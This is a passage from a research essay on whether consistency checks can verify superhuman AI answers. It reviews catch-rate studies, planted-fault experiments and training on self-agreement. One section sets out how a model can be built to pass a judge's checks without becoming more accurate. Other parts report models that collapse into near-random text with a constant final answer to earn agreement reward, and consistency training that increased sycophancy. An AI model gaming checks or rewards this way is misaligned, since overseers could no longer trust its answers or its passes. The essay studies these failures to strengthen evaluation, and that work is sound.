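| Swapping the two sides of a symmetrical relation changes nothing | Finding relations in a text | 6% |
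| Asking the same question again gives the same answer | All four tasks | 10% |
| Emphasising adverbs make the sentiment stronger | Judging sentiment | 14% |
| Capital letters make the sentiment stronger | Judging sentiment | 21% |
| Adding a negation changes the answer | All four tasks | 27% |
| Swapping the two sides of an asymmetrical relation reverses it | Finding relations in a text | 80% |

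Logical rules appear near both ends of this table. The transitivity rule has the lowest rate partly because it is lenient. If A implies B and B implies C, a model should conclude that A implies C, but this check also accepts the answer that A and C have no clear relation. The 80% rate comes from the task with the most violations overall. Since the models changed 10% of their answers even when the question stayed the same, random variation probably accounts for part of the other rates.

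False alarms make the rates even harder to compare. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these experiments, reports that 0% to 70% of violations were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task. A rule with a 27% violation rate and 70% false alarms would find real errors in only about 8% of tests, fewer than a rule with a 14% violation rate and no false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the program that compares two texts effectively becomes part of the test, so a different similarity threshold would give different rates.

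Cho and colleagues also compared the results with known answers. On average across the rules, the model's original answer was wrong in about 36% of tests, and the checks flagged fewer than a third of those. In another 11% of tests, the model broke the rule even though its original answer was right. Some of these were false alarms, but in others the error was in the answer to the altered question.

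### Known errors in finance questions

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows in more detail what consistency checks miss. They took 200 questions from each of four sources: two levels of the CFA exam for investment analysts, the CMT exam for analysts of market trends, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. The exam questions are multiple-choice. Language models made up to ten kinds of change to each question and wrote three variants for each kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the originals and the variants, producing 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one kind of change.

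The original answer was wrong in 2,014 observations. A consistency check flagged 801 of these (40%) because the model's answers scored below 0.8 out of 1 for consistency, and it missed the other 60%. The check also flagged 1,577 observations in which the original answer was right. A judge who kept only the answers that weren't flagged would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Based on the published counts, the catch rate by source was 52% for the first CFA level, 42% for the second, 40% for CMT and only 17% for FinQA.

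Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the highly consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. This seems to follow from the scoring rather than reveal something about the models. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, the score is 1 if all four agree and 0.59 if one differs, so a score of at least 0.8 means they are identical. The counts fit this explanation. There were 942 identical errors, the same as the number of highly consistent errors in the three multiple-choice exams, and the other 271 highly consistent errors match the number from FinQA.

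By the same formula, four multiple-choice answers cannot produce a score between 0.59 and 1. That is why the results hardly changed when they raised the threshold from 0.6 to 1, though they took this as evidence that few of the errors were borderline.

The table breaks down the highly consistent errors by kind of change. The middle columns show them as a percentage of each model's observations.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Identical throughout |
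|---|---|---|---|
| Add true background facts | 9.48% | 5.28% | 193 of 258 |
| Add irrelevant text | 7.83% | 9.65% | 0 of 67 |
| Paraphrase | 6.38% | 5.27% | 113 of 165 |
| Swap symmetrical conditions | 6.27% | 4.41% | 53 of 57 |
| Reword the wrong options | 5.52% | 3.49% | 80 of 80 |
| Reorder the options | 5.32% | 4.42% | 136 of 136 |
| Repeat with a different reasoning prompt | 4.98% | 4.86% | 122 of 175 |
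| Translate | 4.31% | 3.98% | 93 of 117 |
| Relabel the options | 3.90% | 4.35% | 116 of 116 |
| Negate the question | 0.24% | 6.26% | 36 of 42 |

These are the errors that each check missed. Calculating a catch rate also requires the total number of errors for each kind of change, which Zhang and colleagues do not give. So the table can't show, for example, that relabelling the options catches more errors than paraphrasing.

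The negation row needs particular caution because Zhang and colleagues define negation as a change that requires a different correct answer, but score consistency by agreement between answers. If a model picks the same option for "Which of these is a current asset?" and "Which of these is not a current asset?", a proper negation check would count an error, but an agreement score counts the pair as consistent. A model that correctly changed its answer would be scored as inconsistent, which may explain some of the flags on right answers.

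They do say they compare answers in a "canonical frame", but they don't define the term. If it means that they converted the answers to negated questions before comparing them, the objection disappears. Claude's unusually low 0.24% suggests that they did not, because a model that responded to the negation would rarely give the same answer throughout. The problem hardly affects the main result, since even if a proper check had caught all 42 of these errors, the share of errors missed would have fallen only from 60% to 58%.

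None of the ten changes relies on a rule of finance, such as the rule that a fixed set of future payments is worth less today if the discount rate rises. The study therefore shows how much consistency checks can miss, but not whether domain invariances would have caught more errors.

Catch rates also depend on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and read documents. In 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, the model took nearly the same steps on every run, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude was more accurate overall, but repeating the question exposed a smaller share of its errors.

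### Changing the logic or only the wording

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, compared logical changes with simple rewording. They wrote 350 question families, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question asks whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the if-then statement with its logical equivalent, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining." Another version puts the question in the passive voice, which changes only the wording.

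The table shows how often each model answered both the base question and the reformulation correctly. The two GPT-5.4 models had reasoning switched off.

| Model | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

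GPT-5.4-mini made far more errors on the contrapositive than on the passive voice. o4-mini's scores on the two differed by only about one point, and Gemini did slightly worse on the passive voice. Reasoning also changed which test was hardest for GPT-5.4-mini, raising its contrapositive score to 94.5% but lowering its score on rewritten statements containing words such as "all" and "some" from 90% to 70%.

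These scores rely on known answers, so they differ slightly from what a judge without the answers would find. A pair counts as a failure if both answers are wrong, even though they agree. This makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which got only about four base questions wrong. About 80 of its 290 contrapositive pairs failed, and at least 76 of those failures contained a contradiction that a judge could have found without the answers.

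The distinction matters more for GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on. In the 50 families about "all" and "some", it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 base questions and 38 double negations. When it gave that answer to both a base question and its double negation, Gu and Chen recorded a failure, but a judge would have found no contradiction.

### Planted faults

Software testers can measure catch rates in a more controlled way. They plant a small fault in a working program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and see whether a rule exposes it. By repeating this with many faults, they can compare rules on the same program.

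In *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues planted 4,733 faults in five Java programs, including one that multiplies matrices. Students with three hours of training wrote 99 valid rules for these programs. A rule scored 0% if it found no more faults than waiting for the program to crash, and 100% if it found as many as comparing every output with the correct one.

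Nineteen rules scored at least 90% on their own, while fourteen scored below 10%. Together, all the rules for a program scored between 96% and 118%, with scores above 100% possible because the rules created new test cases. On average, three to six randomly chosen rules were enough to reach 90%.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the least effective sets contained similar rules. They asked four experienced testers to group the rules by similarity, then compared sets of rules drawn from different groups with random sets of the same size. The diverse sets found significantly more faults, and more reliably, in 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program. A judge should therefore prefer a few different rules to many similar ones.

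According to later studies, *Case Studies on the Selection of Useful Relations in Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2004) found that good rules make the program run very differently on the linked inputs. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2025) gives the example of a program that should calculate the difference between x and y, ignoring the sign. It correctly returns x − y when x is larger, but otherwise returns y − x + 1, which is one too many.

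The program returns 2 for (2, 3). Swapping the inputs exposes the fault, because the program then uses its other formula and returns 1. Adding 10 to both inputs does not expose it, because the program repeats the same mistake and returns 2 for (12, 13).

*On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities* (Cao, Zhou and Chen, 2013) tested this idea on 83 faulty programs by counting, for each rule, the code branches that only one of the two linked inputs used. The more such branches there were, the more often the faulty programs broke the rule, with an average correlation of 0.75. Ba and colleagues examined 64 real bugs found with such rules in databases, compilers and logic solvers. Developers had fixed 50 of them in code that only one of the linked inputs ran.

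This does not apply directly to neural networks, which do much the same arithmetic on every input. But a similar principle may explain why the colour swap found the fewest violations, since it hardly changes the input to Leela's network.

Ba and colleagues also roughly compare the two kinds of rule on the same software. One method uses three-valued logic. A condition is true, false or unknown for any row in a database, so three queries, one for each case, must together return every row. The other method relies on how databases work. A database usually takes shortcuts to find matching rows quickly, and it must find the same number of matches if it tests every row instead.

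On the databases SQLite and DuckDB, the logical rules exposed 1.7% to 2.6% of planted faults, and the shortcut rule exposed 1.6% to 1.7%. These rates are low partly because each test ran only about a fifth of the code. The logical rules did slightly better, but the shortcut rule is the only domain invariance in the comparison.

Rules of the same kind can differ much more in how many faults they expose. In *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), the most effective rule for BBMap, a program that matches DNA fragments to a genome, exposed 60% of planted faults. A rule based on reading the opposite DNA strand exposed 36%, and one about the fragments' quality scores exposed only 3%. All of these rules are specific to the field, so whether a rule is a domain invariance is a poor guide to how many faults it will find.

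Experiments with planted faults probably overstate how well consistency checks would work on a superhuman model. Changing one symbol in a program often breaks several rules, but a model's misconception can satisfy many of them. The experiments also count a fault as found if any of up to a thousand test cases exposes it. This shows that the program is faulty, but not which of its answers are wrong. A rule that exposed 60% of faulty programs could still miss most of their wrong outputs.

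### Measuring a check before trusting it

These results suggest that a judge should not trust a check until someone has measured its catch rate on questions with known answers. On the finance questions, catch rates ranged from 17% to 52% with the same models and largely the same checks, which would have been hard to predict from the rules alone.

The more errors a check catches, the stronger the evidence that an answer that passes is correct. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and a check gives no false alarms. If the check catches 52% of the errors, about 5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it catches only 17%, more than 8% are wrong, so a pass gives the judge very little extra reason to trust an answer.

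The case for measurement is weaker when a check finds a violation. If a chess engine gives incompatible scores to a position and its rotation, at least one score is wrong, even if no one has measured how many errors the rotation check misses. Measurement matters more when the rule may be false or the tester may have misapplied it.

It is also unclear how well a measured catch rate carries over to harder questions. Questions with known answers are usually easier than those for which people need a superhuman model. The catch rate fell from 52% on the first CFA level to 42% on the second. Measuring at several levels of difficulty would at least show whether the rate falls as questions get harder. With chess engines, a tester could check the scores from a short search against those from a much longer one, then lengthen the short search and repeat the test.

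### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how many known errors logical relations and domain invariances catch when the same model answers the same questions. Cho and colleagues used the same models, but many of their rules applied to different tasks. Hu and colleagues tested language models on reworded and rotated chess positions, but used different positions for each test.

A fair comparison is possible with chess endgames that have no pawns and at most seven pieces. Tablebases give the correct result for these positions, so the tester would know which answers were wrong. For each position, the tester could ask a language model three sets of eight questions, each in a separate session:

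| Set | Questions |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | White's chance of winning on each of the eight rotations and reflections |
| Logic | The chance, on the original board, that White wins, White does not win, Black wins, Black does not win, the game is drawn, it is not drawn, White wins or draws, and Black wins or draws |
| Repetition | White's chance of winning on the original board, asked eight times |

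All three sets include the original question, and the tester would count the model's answer to it as wrong if it was on the wrong side of 50%. To avoid arbitrary thresholds, the tester could rank the positions in each set by the size of the inconsistency and count the wrong answers among the top 5%. Repetition is the control, since rotating the board helps only if symmetry catches more errors than asking the same question eight times. To compare severity, the tester could also ask the model for a move and count how often it threw away a win or a draw.

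Chess may favour symmetry checks because its symmetries are exact, so the experiment would need a second field. Bond pricing could work because a formula gives the right price and the price must fall when the market interest rate rises. In either field, the tester could also reuse the answers to see whether four questions of each kind catch more errors than eight of one kind, as the results on diverse rules suggest.

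## What a pass means once models are built to pass

The models in the finance study were not built to pass its consistency checks. But a developer who knows which checks a judge will run can make a model pass them without making its answers more accurate. If wrong answers are as likely to pass as right ones, a pass is no evidence that an answer is right.

### Three ways to pass a symmetry check

Suppose a chess engine sometimes gives different scores to a pawnless board and its rotation. The developer can fix this without changing the engine by converting each board to a standard form:

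1. Generate all eight versions of the board.
2. Write each version as a line of text.
3. Keep the version that comes first in alphabetical order.
4. Have the engine score that version, and return the score for the original board.

Equivalent boards produce the same eight lines, so the engine always scores the same line. The engine now passes every rotation and reflection check, provided it scores a given board the same way each time.

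The errors need not shrink at all. In the earlier example, a model answered 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 on four versions of an input whose right answer was 0.3, for a mean squared error of 0.10. With a standard form, the model answers either 0.5 every time, for a squared error of 0.04, or 0.7 every time, for 0.16. If alphabetical order has nothing to do with accuracy, the two cases are equally likely and the expected error is still 0.10.

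The second method averages over the orbit. The developer has the engine score every version and returns the mean. As shown earlier, this removes exactly the spread the check could detect and leaves the error the versions share. It also takes one evaluation per version.

The third method builds the symmetry into the network. A very simple evaluator might have a weight for each kind of piece on each square and add up the weights. Rotations and reflections map the four corners onto one another, so a knight must have the same weight on all four. The 64 squares fall into ten such groups, which leaves ten weights for the knight instead of 64. In a larger network, the developer makes the layers share weights so that turning the board only turns the intermediate results. The last layer then adds these up over all the squares, so the board's orientation doesn't affect the output.

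A symmetric network can also become more accurate, because whatever it learns from one board applies to that board's seven other rotations and reflections, but the check cannot show whether its accuracy has improved.

| Method | Answer to each of the four versions | Mean squared error | Evaluations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Standard form | 0.5 every time or 0.7 every time | 0.04 or 0.16 | 1 |
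| Orbit average | 0.6 every time | 0.09 | 4 |
| Symmetric network | The same value every time | Depends on training | 1 |

A symmetric network passes even before training, when its weights are random. A violation in any of these systems would only indicate a mistake in the code, such as a conversion that ignored castling rights.

Developers may still be right to build a rule in. Calculating forces from an energy makes the closed-loop test useless to a judge, but it also stops simulated water from heating itself, which matters much more than keeping the check.

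The judge can sometimes recover the information lost when a model is built to pass. If the engine averages its scores over all the symmetric versions of a board, the developer can share the individual scores, and their spread is as informative as before. If the engine first converts each board to a standard form, the judge can test it without the conversion, but a network trained only on standard boards may fail on the others for reasons that never affect its users. If the network itself is symmetric, the judge can't recover the information this way because there is no unsymmetrical version to test.

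### Asking a model to be consistent

Negation is nearly as easy to satisfy as a board symmetry. A developer can ask for the probabilities of P and "not P" and answer P with

[F(P) + 1 − F(not P)] / 2

This is an average over an orbit of two statements, P and "not P". If a program writes the negation exactly, their probabilities will always add up to 1. Consistency across paraphrases is harder to guarantee because nobody can list every wording of a question.

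In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried to achieve both kinds of consistency with instructions alone. One prompt told the model to write the opposite question and then answer both together, so it would work through the same pair whichever question it received. The other told it to rewrite the question in a standard wording and answer that version, which applies the standard-form method to language. The table shows the rates of strong violations.

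| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard wording | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard wording | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

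The opposite-question prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4's strong negation violations, but violations rose on the other two checks, by only about five questions out of 104 for paraphrase and five sets out of 51 for Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues do not consider the Bayes' rule increase significant, and for GPT-3.5-turbo that rate fell. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the improvement did not extend to the other checks than that it made results on them worse.

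The standard-wording prompt did not help with paraphrase. The models did not reliably convert different wordings of a question into the same one, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions also confused them. Standardizing a question is harder than standardizing a chessboard, which takes a few lines of code, because it requires understanding the question.

### ArbitrageForecaster

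Paleka and colleagues tried correcting the forecasts afterwards. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes the linked questions for a chosen check.
2. It asks an ordinary forecaster, GPT-4o-mini, for a probability on each.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit those answers, and returns the one for the original question.

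If the forecaster gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing, ArbitrageForecaster answers about 45%.

One round of ArbitrageForecaster does not guarantee consistency. Suppose the underlying forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two figures to answer the first question and the last two to answer the second, so its answers are about 55% and 65%, still ten points apart.

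Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. Each round of a two-question check doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16. Each round improved consistency on the check used for the correction. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both.

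However, they found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem that coherent forecasts can always beat incoherent ones on the Brier score, because the theorem applies only to the total for the whole set. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a bill passing and 60% to it failing, changing both to 50% improves the total. But if the bill passes, the penalty on the forecast that it would pass rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

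*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also found mixed effects from a similar correction. Moving a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set raised its accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered its accuracy on pairs made of two versions of the same question from 50.0% to 46.8%.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training can change far more than a prompt or a correction can. The simplest relation to train on is repetition, the rule that the same question should get the same answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one, without using the true answers.

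On two sets of competition problems, training on the majority answer roughly doubled accuracy on new problems, about the same gain as training on the true answers. On a harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers finally reached. It then collapsed while agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the full reward.

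*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on majority votes in science. One problem was about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer.

In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under training on true answers, but accuracy did not rise with it, so a judge who watched only agreement would have seen steady progress. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence had matched its correctness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves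 that, for a single problem, this kind of training drives the model's most likely answer towards certainty, whether it is right or wrong.

That proof does not explain why accuracy improves at first on problems where the majority is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a convincing explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines updates from many problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong majorities on unrelated problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct majorities push it in a common direction. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

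They tested this by corrupting the true labels. Flipping 30% of them at random left the direction of training intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Training on agreement can therefore correct scattered mistakes but not a misconception that affects many problems in the same way. Training on true answers still produced better final results than training on agreement.

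Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse in three ways. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, took the majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, such as discarding uncertain majorities, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

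Rewarding agreement across different wordings also helps. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a method that did this stayed stable on three models, while plain majority voting declined sharply. Adding paraphrases made collapse less likely in these experiments, but a model that answered 0 to everything would still be perfectly consistent and earn as much reward as it would without them.

### Training on logical relations

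*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) reports the most impressive gains in accuracy. Its method has a pretrained model label a set of statements as true or false, then searches for labels that the model can predict well from one another and that obey a simple logical rule. The rule is that two different answers to a mathematical or factual question cannot both be true or, for comparisons, that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

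Training on the resulting labels gave 77.0% accuracy at recognising correct mathematical solutions, compared with 78.1% for training on true labels. The figures for recognising true claims were 90.9% and 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from human annotators.

The logical rules contributed less to this success than the first criterion did. Without them, results on the factual questions were only moderately worse, but on the comparisons the search almost always ended with the same label on every statement. Wen and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly prevent such trivial solutions and that most of the accuracy comes from knowledge already in the model.

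They also designed a task that the method could not solve. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model had no way to know this, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. This fits the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) that training for coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. A judge of a superhuman model usually doesn't know whether that condition holds.

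*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* trained a small model with a penalty for the profit a bettor could guarantee from its inconsistencies on two relations: negation, and agreement between a Russian yes/no version of a question and an English true/false version. In the first four runs, negation violations fell about a hundredfold, but two runs collapsed, and their accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some collapsed models put every probability near 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

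The next experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on facts with known answers. Eight of ten runs then avoided collapse. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on facts without either penalty. This difference is small enough to be noise, but it shows that models can become more consistent without becoming less accurate. Training on the known facts alone did not reduce disagreement between the two versions of a question, so that improvement came from the betting penalty.

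Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend the same combination for language models in general, because a model can trivially satisfy many consistency rules if nothing ties it to the truth. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. For a superhuman model, developers would have to take the known answers from easier questions and hope that the benefit carries over to harder ones.

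### Held-out checks

A judge can keep some checks secret from the developer. This would have shown that the 2023 prompts and ArbitrageForecaster each improved the check they targeted without reliably improving others.

Training produced more encouraging results in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, where violations of transitivity fell below the original model's level although training had not targeted them. A second family of models was also tested with a negation phrase that had never appeared in training. Violations were well above the level for the familiar phrase, where they were nearly absent, but remained 24 times lower than in models without consistency training. The improvement was therefore mostly general, though part of it depended on the wording.

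For symmetries, the judge has to withhold a whole rule, because an engine that converts every board to a standard form will pass the symmetry check on any new board. The engine could still fail a rule about the effect of the best move.

Nor can held-out logical checks expose the forecaster that treats every basic question as a coin toss, unless one of those questions implies another.

### Random and adversarial checks

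Paleka and colleagues propose choosing checks at random, especially during training, where running all of them would take a lot of compute. Preparing for a few known checks is then less likely to be enough to pass. If a developer has tuned a forecaster on three of the ten checks and the judge picks two at random, the chance that both are among those three is one in fifteen. But random choice doesn't help if the forecaster can pass all ten with uninformative forecasts.

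They also suggest an adversary, a second model that writes checks it expects the first to fail. They tested neither idea, but *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* includes a small trial of an adversary. A network chose among eight possible sets of bets, four based on real logical relations and four on false ones, such as treating a statement and the negation of an unrelated statement as opposites. Without being told which were real, it learned to place 75% of its stakes on the real ones, up from about half. Training against it reduced violations about as much as training against a perfect bettor.

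The trial had a great advantage over ordinary use because its scoring program could identify the real relations, so bets on false ones earned nothing. In free text, an adversary rewarded for every apparent violation would have an incentive to write subtly false paraphrases. A better forecaster might appear inconsistent on more of them, because it would notice that "deaths" and "casualties" are different and give them different probabilities. The judge therefore needs a reliable way to verify that the relations are real before rewarding the adversary, such as quoting the original questions exactly.

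In chess, a program can guarantee that two boards are equivalent, so a genetic search could safely look for Leela's worst inconsistencies. But the same search would find nothing in an engine that averaged its scores over all equivalent versions of a board, because those versions would all get the same score.

### Where fresh checks come from

New logical checks are far easier to create. Adding a fourth unrelated event to a set of three raises the number of possible questions from 254 to 65,534, and new events appear in the news every day. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding questions to a set can never reduce the largest guaranteed profit, so a judge loses nothing by asking more, apart from the cost.

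The judge can also change the text around a question. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions about stock returns, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70% or that the user's gut feeling was a probability of 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the fifteen models they tested, significantly less coherent, sometimes by a factor of about ten. A developer could train a model on these notes, but the judge could easily write others.

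This variety also makes logical consistency harder to fake than symmetry. An engine can calculate all eight versions of a board from the board itself, whereas a forecaster that sees one question at a time cannot list every other question that might be linked to it. Simple shortcuts, such as treating all events as independent, fail as soon as the judge finds two questions where one implies the other.

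New domain rules are scarcer. A chessboard has only eight orientations, and finding another kind of rule takes knowledge of the game. In physics or law, an expert may have to establish when a rule applies. But a new domain rule can detect errors that logical checks can't. For example, a forecaster can give coherent probabilities for every possible outcome of a simulation and still expect water to heat up without a source of energy.

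Some domain rules are also hard to satisfy without giving better answers. An engine that satisfied the full chess equation at every position, and scored finished games correctly, would have solved chess. But a judge can test only a few positions, so an engine could pass most of those tests by calling every unfinished game a draw. Such an engine would break the equation only where a player could checkmate on the next move, so the judge should include those positions.
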